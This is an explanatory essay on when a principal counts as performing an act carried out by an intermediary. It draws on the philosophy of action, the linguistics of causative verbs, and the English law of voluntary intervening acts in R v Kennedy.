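# Acting through another agent: when does the person who gives the instruction perform the act?

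## What it means to do one thing by doing another

People often act through others. A shop owner has an employee order stock, an officer orders soldiers to fire, a minister speaks through a press secretary, and many people now leave purchases and correspondence to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Each arrangement has a principal, the person or group who instructs, orders or authorises another to act, and an intermediary, the person or AI agent through whom the principal acts. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have asked when the principal counts as having performed the act. A woman who flips a switch turns on the light, but it is less clear whether a woman who tells her assistant to sell her car thereby sells it.

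The light switch example comes from the philosophy of action, which studies the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Philosophers developed its main concepts using cases with one person, and these concepts have to be clear before we apply them to cases with two.

### The "by" relation

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard example in 1963. Someone comes home and flips a switch, and the light alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells it, he alerts the burglar by illuminating the room, illuminates the room by turning on the light, and turns on the light by flipping the switch. Here "by" stands for a relation between two of his acts.

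The relation holds in only one direction, so the man does not flip the switch by turning on the light. It also extends through a series of acts. He alerts the burglar by turning on the light, which he does by flipping the switch, so he also alerts the burglar by flipping the switch. The relation requires no plan or purpose, as the philosopher Alvin Goldman notes in *Action and Crime* (1994), since the man alerts the burglar without meaning to. He flips the switch by moving his finger, but he does not move his finger by doing anything else. Goldman calls something a person can do in this direct way a basic act.

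The "by" relation is different from cause and effect, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Cascades*, the linguist Sebastian Löbner (2018) distinguishes them with the example of Amy, who turns on a light and so wakes her baby. Her turning on the light causes an event, the baby's waking. It does not cause her act of waking the baby, which is a second act that she does by turning on the light.

### Act trees

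In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Goldman drew the acts a person performs on one occasion as a tree. A basic act is at the root, and a line runs up from each act to whatever the person does by doing it. He called this relation level-generation and said that the lower act generates the higher one. He distinguished four kinds of level-generation, and the examples below are his.

In causal generation, the lower act causes an event, and the higher act consists in the agent's causing that event. For example, a man kills George by firing a gun if the shot causes George's death. Similarly, someone can prevent a fly from entering the house by closing a door.

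In conventional generation, a rule makes doing one thing in certain circumstances count as doing another. For example, a driver signals a turn by extending an arm out of the window, and a chess player checkmates an opponent by moving the queen to a certain square.

In simple generation, the circumstances are enough to make doing one thing a way of doing another, without any such rule or further effect. If George has just jumped six feet, anyone who jumps six feet three inches outjumps him. A person who has promised to be home by midnight breaks the promise by coming home after midnight.

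Augmentation generation adds a detail to the lower act, as when someone says "hello" loudly or runs at eight miles an hour. Goldman had doubts about grouping this kind with the others, and Löbner sets it apart with good reason, because nobody can say "hello" loudly without saying "hello", whereas a driver can signal without putting an arm out of the window.

One of Goldman's trees contains all four kinds of generation. A man moves his head, and moves it from side to side (augmentation). He thereby indicates refusal (conventional), which in the circumstances amounts to declining the nomination for vice-president (simple). By declining, he disappoints his followers (causal) and breaks a long-standing tradition (simple). Shaking his head also upsets his glasses, which forms a separate branch of the tree.

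Branches matter because someone can do two things by doing a third, without doing either of the two by doing the other. In a later example of Goldman's, Ned plays the piano and by doing so puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. He does not wake Molly by putting Dolly to sleep. Other people come into Ned's tree only as part of his own acts, so the tree includes his putting Dolly to sleep but not her falling asleep, which is an event he causes.

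Goldman's general definition makes this restriction explicit. It concerns act-tokens, that is, particular doings by a particular person at a particular time. Löbner reproduces it from page 43 of the 1970 book, with the lettering changed. Act A level-generates act A′ if and only if all of the following hold:

- A and A′ are "distinct act-tokens of the same agent" and are not on the same level. (Two acts are on the same level if one act generates both and both generate the same further acts, as with hitting the tallest man in the room and hitting the wealthiest, when one man is both.)
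- Neither act comes after the other or forms a stretch of it in time, and the agent does not do one while also doing the other, as people walk while whistling.
- There is a set of conditions C* such that A and C* together entail A′, though neither does so alone. Without doing A, the agent would not have done A′. Without C*, the agent would still have done A but would not have done A′.

So the definition requires the same agent to perform both acts. Goldman's separate condition for causal generation, which Pfeifer (1989) quotes in *Actions and Other Events*, also requires one agent, S, to perform both the generating act and the generated act.

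Hector-Neri Castañeda, Jonathan Bennett and Hugh McCann attacked the definition with pairs of acts that satisfy it although neither is a way of doing the other. Goldman allowed in 1994 that his account may have had flaws, but held that there is still a "by" relation to analyse. These objections count against the definition as a sufficient condition. They do not affect the same-agent clause, which restricts what the definition covers. But the clause is part of a definition, and each of Goldman's illustrations of it has only one person acting. The clause reflects how he used the tree and is not an argument that nobody can do anything by way of another person's act.

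### One act or many

Goldman's tree contains many acts where other philosophers see one. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who moves his arm, operates a pump, replenishes a house's water supply and poisons the inhabitants. She held that he performs a single action. In those circumstances, moving his arm up and down is operating the pump, and it is also poisoning the household. The four descriptions form the "in order to" series of his reasons, in which each gives a means to the next. Davidson likewise treated the light switch example as a single act with four descriptions. Both held that if a person does one thing by doing another, her act of doing the one is her act of doing the other.

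Goldman's main argument against treating these as a single act is that the act would need incompatible properties. Ned's playing the piano caused Molly to wake, but his putting Dolly to sleep did not, so they cannot be the same act. The "by" relation raises a similar problem. The man alerts the burglar by turning on the light. If alerting the burglar is the same act as moving his finger, then he moves his finger by turning on the light, which is absurd.

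Michael Moore, a legal philosopher, replied to the argument from causes that the sentences it relies on are true and sound odd only because they repeat information. Goldman answers that this explanation fits some examples but not Ned's. Pfeifer, who defends the one-act view, questions whether the "by" relation really holds in only one direction. He sees no reason why "he signalled by raising his arm" and "he raised his arm by signalling" could not both be true of one driver. Moore also complained that Goldman's way of counting acts makes even the laziest people very busy. Goldman replies that busyness depends on effort, and that a person twiddling her thumbs can perform any number of acts with little effort.

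The dispute can matter in practice. Pfeifer quotes the philosopher Monroe Beardsley on a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a bar in Wildwood, New Jersey. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asked how the two possession offences could each be a crime with its own punishment if they were not distinct actions.

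Which view is right, however, matters little for acting through others. On Goldman's view, whether a principal did a certain thing by giving an order depends on whether the principal's tree has a further act above the giving of the order. On the view of Anscombe and Davidson, it depends on whether the giving of the order has a further true description. Speakers often widen the description of an act to include its consequences, which philosophers call the accordion effect. Neither view by itself determines how far the description may be widened when the consequence is another person's act. Both start from one person who does one thing by doing another, since the Anscombe-Davidson thesis has a single "her" on both sides and Goldman's definition has a single agent.

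### Ann, Ben and the car

Ann owns a car and employs Ben as her assistant. On Monday she asks him to sell it. On Thursday Ben agrees a price with a buyer, signs the contract and hands over the keys.

Ann's tree, read from the root upwards, looks like this:

- Ann moves her lips and tongue.
- Ann utters the words "Please sell my car".
- Ann tells Ben to sell the car.
- Ann gets Ben to sell the car.

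Ben's tree has a root of its own:

- Ben moves his hand.
- Ben signs the contract.
- Ben sells the car.
- Ben does what Ann asked.

The top line of Ann's tree is an ordinary case of causal generation. Ann causes Ben to sell the car by telling him to, and her getting him to sell it consists in her causing that event. The same pattern holds when Ned puts Dolly to sleep, except that the event Ann causes is itself an act. She causes it by inducement, giving someone a reason on which they then act.

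Ben's selling of the car cannot go on Ann's tree. It fails the same-agent clause, and it also fails the clause on time, because Ann spoke on Monday and Ben sold the car on Thursday. English usage fits this result. "Ann got the car sold by telling Ben" is good English, and Ann does both the getting and the telling. "Ben sold the car by Ann's telling him to" does not describe how Ben sold it. Ann's telling Ben is a cause of his selling the car, but the "by" relation does not hold between the two acts.

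The gap in Ann's case exists because someone else acts in between, not because of the delay from Monday to Thursday. Delays occur in one-person cases too. In an example that Pfeifer discusses, Donald shoots Alvin at noon and Alvin dies at midnight. Philosophers disagree about when the killing took place, and some think it lasted until the death, but nobody doubts that Donald killed Alvin.

If Ann sold the car by telling Ben to sell it, her tree needs one more line, "Ann sells the car", with Ann as the agent. Goldman treats act-tokens as identical only if they share agent, property and time, so Ann's selling and Ben's would be two acts even though the car changes hands once. On Davidson's view, there would also be two events that we can call a selling, Ann's speaking on Monday and Ben's signing on Thursday. On either view, "Ann sold the car" could be true even if Ben's act was not hers.

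Two of Goldman's kinds of generation might supply the missing line on the tree. If selling a car were simply causing it to change hands for money, as killing is causing a death, then Ann's telling Ben to sell the car could causally generate her selling it. This might fail if Ben's free choice to go along means that the result isn't Ann's doing. Conventional generation would need a rule under which Ann's instruction counts as her selling the car once Ben has signed. Such a rule might rest on authorisation, the act by which a principal gives someone the power to act in her name. In either case, it may matter how much Ann left Ben to decide, such as the price or the buyer.

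Some verbs seem to allow for several agents. Löbner (2017), in *Cascades and Grammar*, keeps the rule that the same agent acts at every level of a tree, but gives an example that is hard to fit with it. Trump, his ghostwriter and the ghostwriter's typist can each be truly said to write the same letter to Merkel, because "write" covers putting characters on paper, composing a text and conveying a content to someone, and each person's writing is at a different level. The example does not show that the president typed anything. It is good evidence about the English verb "write" but weaker evidence about acts, since it fits equally well with the view that the three people do different things which share a name.

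### Four separate questions

People who disagree about Ann and Ben often confuse four questions: who performed the act, who caused the result, who is to blame, and who is legally bound or liable.

A person who performs an act under a given description has authorship of it under that description. Ben has authorship of signing the contract, and Ann has authorship of telling him to sell the car. It is an open question whether Ann also has authorship of selling the car.

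Causing something takes less than doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who uses her right arm to push her paralysed left arm along a path. Moving her right arm is her action, while the left arm's movement is only an effect of that action. Ann could similarly cause a sale without performing it. She might grumble about parking fees in Ben's hearing, and Ben might sell the car as a misguided favour. Her grumbling would be one of the causes of the sale, though she neither told him to sell the car nor wanted him to.

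Blame depends on further facts, including what a person knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* makes clear that, on both Davidson's view and Goldman's, the man who turns on the light alerts the burglar. But he does so unintentionally, and few would blame him for it. Suppose that the car belongs to Ann's sister and only Ann knows this. Most people would blame Ann and excuse Ben, even though Ben signed.

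Legal responsibility can differ from all of these. If Ben has the authority to sell the car, the contract will normally bind Ann, regardless of which of them counts as having sold it. If Ben carelessly knocks down a cyclist while driving the car to the buyer as part of his job, Ann will be liable as his employer in many legal systems, even though she knocked no one down and even if she was not careless.

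## Hiring a killer and having a palace built: which verbs name the principal as the doer

As most English speakers use the word "kill", a woman who hires an assassin has not killed her rival. The assassin killed him, and she had him killed. Yet people say that Louis XIV built the palace of Versailles, although he laid none of the stones himself. In both cases, a principal gives other people a reason to act, they act on it, and the principal gets the intended result.

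Ann's sale of her car is more like having a palace built than hiring a killer, because "Ann sold her car last week" sounds natural even when Ben did all the work. If that sentence is true, her tree may have a line for selling the car after all. Whether it does depends on why English speakers accept some sentences of this kind and reject others.

### Stretching and squeezing a description

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg named the accordion effect in a 1965 essay. *What is the accordion effect?* (Fockner, 2013) retells his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter's opening the door caused Paul's death, that his startling Paul caused it, or that Peter killed Paul. Like an accordion, the description of what Peter did can be stretched to include the death, as in "Peter killed Paul", or squeezed down to "Peter opened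 a door".

Feinberg held that the accordion effect requires a verb for causing the particular result, as "kill" means to cause death. English has no such verb for accidents. The philosopher John Atwell pointed out that a driver who runs a stop light and causes an accident has not "accidented" anything. For Feinberg, the effect therefore does not apply to this case or to the bare statement that Peter caused Paul's death. He also excluded simple actions such as raising one's arm, because they have no causal components to separate.

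Davidson dropped these conditions. In his version, the accordion effect reduces to the principle that "an agent causes what his actions cause". On this principle, the driver caused the accident regardless of which words English has.

Michael Bratman, another American philosopher of action, compared the two versions in 2006, calling Davidson's principle D and Feinberg's principle F. According to principle F, when someone's act causes a change in a thing, there is often, though not always, a specific verb for causing that change that applies to the agent. Where there is such a verb, the accordion effect occurs. Bratman found this dependence on vocabulary artificial, and the stop light example supports him, because the driver's relation to the accident would be the same if English had a verb for causing an accident.

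Fockner replies that Feinberg had a different purpose from Davidson's. In 1949 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had argued that sentences about actions serve mainly to ascribe responsibility. Critics objected that this was true only of offences and poor performances. Feinberg wanted a version of Hart's claim that also covered faultless acts. He started from the idea that calling something the cause of a result already means holding it responsible in one sense, as when we say that a low-pressure system is responsible for bad weather. He then tried to show that many sentences about what someone did contain a hidden statement about what that person caused.

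So Feinberg started with "Peter killed Paul" and took it apart, whereas Davidson started with Peter's movement and added its effects. On this reading, Feinberg's conditions make sense because there is no hidden causation to extract from "Peter caused Paul's death", which mentions it openly, or from "he raised his arm", which contains none. Fockner concludes that the two principles differ only in direction.

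This explains Feinberg's conditions well, but the direction in which we redescribe an act matters more than Fockner allows. The linguists Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal note in *Direct causation* that "Sam killed Lee" entails "Sam caused Lee to die", but not the reverse. Replacing "caused Lee to die" with "killed Lee" can therefore make a true sentence false, and it often does when one person acts through another.

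### Moving someone's finger

Suppose Ann asks Ben to raise his index finger, and he does. Ann has caused Ben to move his finger, but she has not moved it. To move it, she would have to take hold of it and lift it, or do something similar.

Bratman showed that principle F must include the words "not always" by distinguishing moving someone's finger from causing him to move it. If Ann asks Ben to move his finger and he does, her request led to the finger's moving. The sentence "Ann moved Ben's finger" is still false, even though English has a suitable verb, "move".

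The qualification protects principle F from counterexamples but also makes it useless as a test of whose act something was, because we have to know whether "Ann moved Ben's finger" is true before we can tell whether it is an instance of the accordion effect. If causation can pass through another person's choice, principle D implies only that Ann caused the finger to move and that the woman who hired the assassin caused her rival's death. To decide whether she killed him, we also need to know what "kill" requires besides causing a death.

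### What "kill" requires

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains the assassin case by the meaning of "kill". On his account, to kill someone is to bring about their death without acting mainly through another person's agency. The woman brought about her rival's death mainly through the assassin's agency, so she did not kill her rival. Her tree would then have lines for hiring the assassin, getting him to kill her rival and bringing about the death, but none for killing. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, lists Davidson, David Lewis and the legal philosopher John Gardner among others who think "kill" excludes an intermediary's intentional act.

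Ludwig's account gives the right answer about Peter and Paul. Paul's heart attack is not something Paul does, so Peter brings about the death without acting through anyone else's agency.

Two of Blomberg's own cases help to show what the requirement is about. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one case, he shoots Mouzone himself. In the other, he tells a violent man called Omar the truth, which is that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Omar had believed that the death was an accident. He now freely decides to take revenge, and shoots Mouzone. Most speakers would say that Stringer killed Mouzone only in the case where he fired the gun. Blomberg sets the probability that Stringer's act will lead to Mouzone's death at 0.8 in both cases, so the reliability of the method cannot explain the difference. Stringer also intends the death in both. The remaining difference that matters for the verb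 is that Omar acts in between. (Blomberg argues that Stringer can be equally to blame in the two cases, but he does not need to say that Stringer killed Mouzone in both.)

Blomberg also offers a counterexample to Ludwig's requirement. People say that Stalin killed Trotsky, though Ramón Mercader drove the ice axe into Trotsky's head. Drawing on work by the psychologist Phillip Wolff, Blomberg suggests that such a sentence is arguably true if we can regard the intermediary's act as enabling the principal to cause the death. Mercader would then be more like a means at Stalin's disposal than a second cause.

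A defender of Ludwig could answer that "Stalin killed Trotsky" is a loose way of saying that Stalin was responsible. The way people correct each other gives this some support. "Stalin didn't kill Trotsky himself, he had him killed" is an ordinary and informative correction, whereas "Louis XIV didn't build Versailles himself, he had it built" is pedantic, because nobody thought otherwise. Still, "Stalin killed Trotsky" sounds much better than the same sentence about a private client who found an assassin through an acquaintance, and Ludwig's definition does not explain why. Stalin commanded the organisation that carried out the murder, and the phrase "mainly through another's agency" may leave room for that sort of control, in which case the requirement has a vague boundary.

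### Six verbs compared

Ludwig's requirement concerns "kill", and other verbs behave differently. Wolff and Gentner (1996), in *What Language Might Tell Us About the Perception of Cause*, say that English speakers accept "Nixon bombed Cambodia" although Nixon didn't drop the bombs himself. Garcia-Godinez, in *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), mentions a landlord who sells property through an estate agent and a jury that delivers its verdict through a foreperson. The table lists these cases with the murder, the palace and a dinner, and its third column gives ordinary English usage.

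| Verb | What the principal did | Do speakers say that the principal did it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| kill | A client hired an assassin | Usually not | A person is dead |
| cook | A host hired a caterer | No | A meal is ready |
| build | A king commissioned a palace | Yes | A palace stands |
| bomb | A president ordered air raids | Yes | Bombs have hit a country |
| sell | A landlord used an estate agent | Yes | The property has a new owner |
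| announce | A jury used a foreperson | Yes | The verdict is public |

The kind of result explains the usage of "sell" and "announce" well. Ownership and verdicts exist under rules, and those rules connect the result to the principal. When a landlord sells a flat through an estate agent, the landlord gives up ownership, since the agent never owned the flat. Similarly, the verdict is the jury's, whoever reads it out. "Evict" belongs with these verbs, since a landlord can evict tenants by having bailiffs do the physical work. These are candidates for Goldman's conventional generation, and Ludwig's theory of proxies concerns acts of this sort.

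The other four verbs describe acts with physical results, so the kind of result does not explain why speakers accept "build" and "bomb" but resist "kill" and "cook". The gravity of the act does not explain it either, since speakers accept "bomb" for an attack on a country but resist "cook" for the harmless act of making dinner.

Scale is a better explanation. One person can cook a dinner or commit a murder alone, so a listener will assume that the person named did it with her own hands. No one can build a palace alone, so the listener takes the sentence to be about the person whose project it was. Changing only the object of the verb can change the judgement. "My neighbour built a bookcase" suggests that the neighbour used a saw, while "my neighbour built a hotel" suggests that she paid for one. Both sentences use "build", and both results are physical objects, so we cannot sort principals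 into doers and non-doers with a list of verbs.

"Nixon bombed Cambodia" raises a further problem. The bombs killed people, and nobody else made a choice between the bombs falling and the deaths. If the bombing was a line on Nixon's own tree, it would causally generate another line above it, and he would have killed those people by bombing them. But on Ludwig's account of "kill" he did not kill them, because the route from his order to their deaths ran mainly through the air crews. So someone who accepts Ludwig's account has to say that Nixon bombed people and that the bombing killed them, but that he did not kill them. One way out is to read "Nixon bombed Cambodia" as reporting his command over the forces that did the bombing. The sentence is then true, but it gives us no reason to add a line for bombing to his tree.

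### A problem for causal theories of action

A similar difficulty arises for the causal theory of action, a widely held account of what actions are, whatever verbs we use to describe them. On this theory, which owes much to Davidson, a bodily movement is an action if the person's reasons cause it in the right way. A man's arm goes up because he wants to attract a waiter and believes that raising it will do so. If a gust of wind lifts his arm, he has not acted.

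When Ann asks Ben to raise his finger, she wants it to go up and believes that he will raise it if asked. Her desire and belief cause her to speak, her words give Ben a reason to raise it, and his reason causes the finger to rise. If causes of causes are also causes, Ann's reasons caused the finger to rise, and in just the way she planned. The theory therefore seems to make the rising of Ben's finger one of Ann's actions.

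Requests and orders plainly affect what people do, so it would be implausible for a supporter of the theory to deny that one person's reasons can cause another person's action. The supporter could instead add a clause saying that the causal chain must not pass through a second agent, but this would give the right answer without explaining why it is right.

The philosopher Jesús Aguilar answers without either move, drawing on Davidson's account of actions and the accordion effect. For Davidson, every action is a basic act. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he wrote. On this account, Ann's action is moving her lips and tongue. We can stretch its description to include its effects, as when we say that she got Ben's finger to go up, but those effects are not further actions of hers, just as the light's going on is not an action of the person who flips the switch.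 The movement of the finger is an effect of Ann's action and a basic act of Ben's.

Ann's reasons can therefore be among the causes of Ben's act without making the act hers. Aguilar thinks people resist the idea of causing someone else's action because they need to recognise each agent's sphere of influence and keep it intact.

This answer deals well with the finger, but it depends on a distinction between Ann's body and Ben's that the causal chain does not supply, since Ben's finger is only further along the chain than Ann's lips. A causal theorist can reasonably reply that moving her lips is a basic act for Ann, whereas affecting Ben's finger is not.

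But Aguilar's answer concerns whose action a bodily movement is, so it does not settle who built Versailles. To say that the king built it is to claim that his giving the orders was his building the palace, just as Peter's opening the door was his killing Paul. Nobody thinks that the king's action consisted of the masons' arm movements. The answer leaves open how many of the consequences of the king's own act we may include when we describe it.

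### Causing and doing

Another way to explain the finger and the assassin is to distinguish doing something from merely causing it. *Causing Things and Doing Things* (Steward 2014) finds such a distinction in *Causation in the Law*, by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Hart and Honoré begin with direct manipulation, which we describe with a simple verb, as in "he pushed it" or "he bent it", without mentioning causes. We then speak of causing harm, as in "he caused a fire", when the case is close enough to direct manipulation. It is not close enough if the harm also needs another human action or an abnormal event.

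Applied to principals, Hart and Honoré's distinction explains why the client has not killed anyone. It would also imply that the king did not build his palace, since many other people had to act for it to be built. So if the distinction explains how we use "kill", something else must explain how we use "build".

Steward herself argues that to act is always to cause a result. When Rupert wakes Rachel, his waking her is his causing her to wake up. On her view, the action is the agent's causing of the result, not an earlier event inside the agent that produces it. She compares the agent to a printer: the movement of the carriage and the transfer of ink help explain why a page comes out, but the whole printer prints the page.

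Steward also separates two things people may want to know when they ask for a cause. A scientist who looks for the causes of cancer wants to find factors that make a difference. In an example from the philosopher Sterling Lamprecht, someone who hears a knock at the door at night wants to know who is there, and a law about how wood produces sound would be no help. In the murder case, the payment is a factor that made a difference, and the assassin is the answer to the question of who fired.

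The client is also an agent, and she arranged the death. If every action is an agent's causing of a result, then her arranging the death and the assassin's shooting are both causings of the same death. Steward's account does not imply that both are killings, because killing requires causing a death but may also require something more, which the account does not specify. Ann and Ben both cause the finger to rise, but only Ben does so as a basic act. That difference does not distinguish the assassin from the client, because the assassin kills by pulling a trigger, so the killing is not a basic act either.

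*Agents and their actions* takes a more radical view, denying both that actions are events and that agents cause their actions. If that is right, the causal theory's problem cannot arise in its usual form, because no event would be both Ben's action and an effect of Ann's reasons. But the rising of the finger is still an event, and we would still have to explain why only one of the two people who helped bring it about moved the finger.

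### Experiments on simple causative verbs

Verbs such as "kill", "break" and "sink" express both the causing and the result. Psychologists and linguists call them lexical causatives and have studied when speakers accept them. Speakers can also use a longer construction, such as "made the boat sink" or "caused the boat to sink". Many linguists hold that lexical causatives are for direct causation, while the longer construction can describe direct or indirect causation. On this view, we can say that a torpedo "sank the boat" or "made the boat sink", but we can only say that cracks in the hull "made the boat sink".

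In 1996 Wolff and Gentner tested what makes causation direct. They showed 20 students at Northwestern University animations in which one marble hit a second, which then hit a third. The students chose between "The blue marble fendled the green marble", "The blue marble made the green marble fendle", or neither. The verbs were made up so that knowledge of particular English verbs would not affect the answers. Some pairs of sentences were about marbles that touched, and others were about the first and third marbles, which did not. In a second experiment, with another 20 students, a human hand replaced the first marble and flicked or carried a marble into the next one.

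| What started the chain | Did the cause touch the object? | Simple verb | "Made" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | Yes | 78% | 20% |
| Marble | No | 8% | 63% |
| Hand | Yes | 61% | 23% |
| Hand | No | 42% | 52% |

The students almost never used the simple verb across a gap when a marble started the chain, but they used it 42% of the time when a hand did. Wolff and Gentner suggest that a person's intention, or her role as the ultimate source of the movement, can make up for the lack of contact. The students also counted the events they saw. When a marble started the chain, they reported a single event in 24% of cases with contact and 3% without it. When a hand did, the figures were 29% and 24%, so the gap made little difference.

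The groups were small, and the 8% and 42% come from different students. A more important limitation for the assassin and the palace is that the intermediary was always a marble. The results show that English speakers will use a simple verb when a person starts the chain and the intermediary is an object, but not whether they will do the same when the intermediary is another person.

An earlier study by the linguist M. S. H. Ammon (1980), which Wolff and Gentner describe, came closer. Children and adults heard a sentence and chose one of three pictures. The first showed a cartoon character bouncing a ball, the second showed a character pointing at another who was bouncing a ball, as if directing her, and the third showed two characters just watching a ball bounce. Both children and adults preferred the first picture for sentences with a simple verb, but their answers were mixed for the longer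 construction. Ammon used still pictures and tested only three verbs with every type of sentence. Participants also had to pick the best match, so their choices do not show that they would have rejected the simple verb for the character who gave directions.

In later experiments, Wolff (2003) found that when something else operated between a girl and a vase, people preferred to say that she caused the vase to break rather than that she broke it. According to Muentener and Lakusta (2011), research on adults shows that the wording people choose depends on whether the cause is alive and whether it acts intentionally. Both factors make a principal who gives an order a better candidate for the doer than a marble. But they don't distinguish the king from the client, since both are people who intend the result.

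Recent theoretical work has moved away from contact as the mark of direct causation. Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal (2025), in *Modelling linguistic causation*, represent causal situations as sets of equations that state how each factor depends on others, and use them to compare change-of-state verbs, such as "open", with the verb "cause". In their model, speakers can pick out a condition as the cause only if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect. The king's order belongs to such a set, along with willing masons and enough stone, and so does the client's payment, along with a competent assassin and a loaded gun. Belonging to a sufficient set therefore cannot by itself explain why we say that the king built the palace and that the client did not kill the victim.

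Another proposal is that people think of a cause as whatever produces the result, even if the result would have happened without it. *Cause and Burn* discusses an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock smashes it. People tend to say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, though Billy's rock would have smashed it a second later. This proposal fits the murder, where the assassin's bullet produces the death, but it fits the palace badly, since the masons' work produced the walls and people still credit the king.

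### Who acts and how English describes it

The marble experiment gives a strong reason not to infer from the verb who performed the act. Students chose the simple verb for 78% of the collisions between marbles that touched, and marbles do not perform acts. A simple causative verb can indicate that the causation was direct, or that the speaker treats it as direct, without implying that its subject is an agent.

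Usage also varies between languages. In *Differences in How English and German Speakers Talk and Reason about CAUSE*, Klettke and Wolff (2003) had speakers of the two languages describe animations of complex events. The two groups differed in the range of situations they described as causal. According to *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition*, a change of wording can be enough to shift people's attention from the causer to the thing affected. Neither finding concerns principals and intermediaries, but both make it risky to infer who acted from usage in one language, since who built Versailles presumably doesn't depend on whether we ask in English or in German.

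The pattern mostly shows how English speakers describe events, but some of the judgements reflect a difference in what people did. Ann did not move Ben's finger, whatever language we describe it in, because she could affect it only by asking him. The landlord's part in the sale also does not depend on the choice of verb, because he owned the flat and a rule makes the agent's signature count.

A practical test is to replace the verb with a description of the result and then ask what the principal did to bring it about. Louis XIV brought about the palace at Versailles by commissioning it and paying for it. The client brought about her rival's death by hiring an assassin. Whether to add that he "built" or she "killed" is then mainly a question about English. Hart and Honoré disagreed with Feinberg over a question about the world, namely whether the client really brought about the death, given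 that the assassin could have refused.

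## The heroin syringe: a free choice between one person's act and the result

In 2007 the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, adopted Hart and Honoré's view of free choices in *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, a case about a man who died after injecting himself with heroin. *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, reproduces the agreed facts from the judgment.

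Simon Kennedy lived in a hostel where Marco Bosque shared a room with Andrew Cody. On 10 September 1996 Kennedy visited the room while Bosque was drinking there. According to Cody, Bosque said that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep", and Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin and handed Bosque a syringe ready for injection. Bosque paid him for it, according to *Kennedy Simon*, a case summary by the Criminal Cases Review Commission. Bosque injected himself and returned the empty syringe, and Kennedy left. Bosque then stopped breathing and died. He had inhaled the contents of his stomach while intoxicated by opiates and alcohol.

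In November 1997 a jury convicted Kennedy of supplying heroin and of manslaughter. According to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Kennedy*, he received five years for the manslaughter. His first appeal failed. In 2004 the Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent the case back to the Court of Appeal because of a later ruling in a similar case. That court upheld the manslaughter conviction again in 2005. It then asked the House of Lords when someone involved in supplying a dangerous drug is guilty of manslaughter if the recipient "freely and voluntarily" takes it and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never," according to a later judgment published by The National Archives. They quashed the manslaughter conviction.

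### "It was his act"

To convict Kennedy of manslaughter, the prosecution had to identify an unlawful act of his that caused Bosque's death. Supplying heroin was unlawful, but the Lords held that it did not cause the death. Injecting oneself with heroin is not a crime in the United Kingdom, so Kennedy could not be Bosque's accomplice. The remaining possibility was an offence under section 23 of the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, which makes it a crime to administer a noxious substance to someone, to cause it to be administered, or to cause someone to take it.

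The section distinguishes doing something from causing another person to do it, much as Ann selling her car differs from Ann getting Ben to sell it. The prosecution accepted that it could not show that Kennedy caused Bosque to take the heroin. It argued instead that Kennedy administered the drug himself, by preparing the syringe and handing it over for immediate use. The Lords replied that when one person administers a substance to another, the other does not ordinarily take it. They said the injection was Bosque's own act, because he had a choice and chose to inject himself, "knowing what he was doing".

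Kennedy's tree therefore has lines for preparing the syringe and supplying the heroin, but none for injecting Bosque. Closer physical help would not have added a line for the injection. The Lords also rejected the Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Rogers* (2003), in which a man held a belt tight around a drug user's arm while the user injected himself.

Someone can cause an act without performing it, so the Lords also explained why Kennedy had not caused Bosque to take the drug. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, said that the criminal law generally assumes free will and treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. If an adult makes a voluntary and informed decision to do something, he said, nobody else causes him to do it. He quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who had written that one person may urge another to do something, or tell him that it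 would benefit him or that it is his duty. Williams accepted that this may make the act much more likely, but said it does not cause the act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove makes the water boil.

### The voluntary intervening act

Lord Bingham also relied on Hart and Honoré, whose book *Causation in the Law* gives the fullest account of this idea. A free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally stops us from tracing the result back to the person who acted earlier. Lawyers call this a voluntary intervening act, or *novus actus interveniens* (Latin for "new intervening act").

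An act is free, in Hart and Honoré's sense, if the person has a fair choice about whether to do it. Threats and emergencies can take that choice away. An act is deliberate if the person means to do it and has the capacity to decide, which rules out reflexes, panic and the acts of young children. It is informed if the person knows the facts that matter. If Kennedy had told Bosque that the syringe contained a mild sedative, Bosque would still have meant to inject himself, but he would not have known what he was injecting, and the death would have been traceable to Kennedy.

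An English case from 1840 illustrates incapacity and ignorance. Catherine Michael wanted her baby dead, so she gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her own five-year-old son found it and gave some to the baby, who died. The boy's act was not a voluntary intervening act, and the court upheld Michael's conviction for murder although neither the nurse nor the boy had done what she planned.

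Hart and Honoré also held that a legal or moral duty can make an act less than fully voluntary. This helps to explain a 1983 case in which a gunman named Pagett used a teenage girl as a shield and fired at the police, who fired back and killed her. The Court of Appeal held that Pagett had caused her death, because the officers were defending themselves and doing their duty. Antje du Bois-Pedain (2021), in *Novus Actus and Beyond*, objects that an officer's conduct in such a case can be voluntary and careless enough to make the police liable in a civil court, so it is odd to call it unfree in a criminal one. The exception for duty would also apply widely. An employee has a duty to follow reasonable instructions, so Ben's sale of the car might not count as voluntary even if he was happy to make it.

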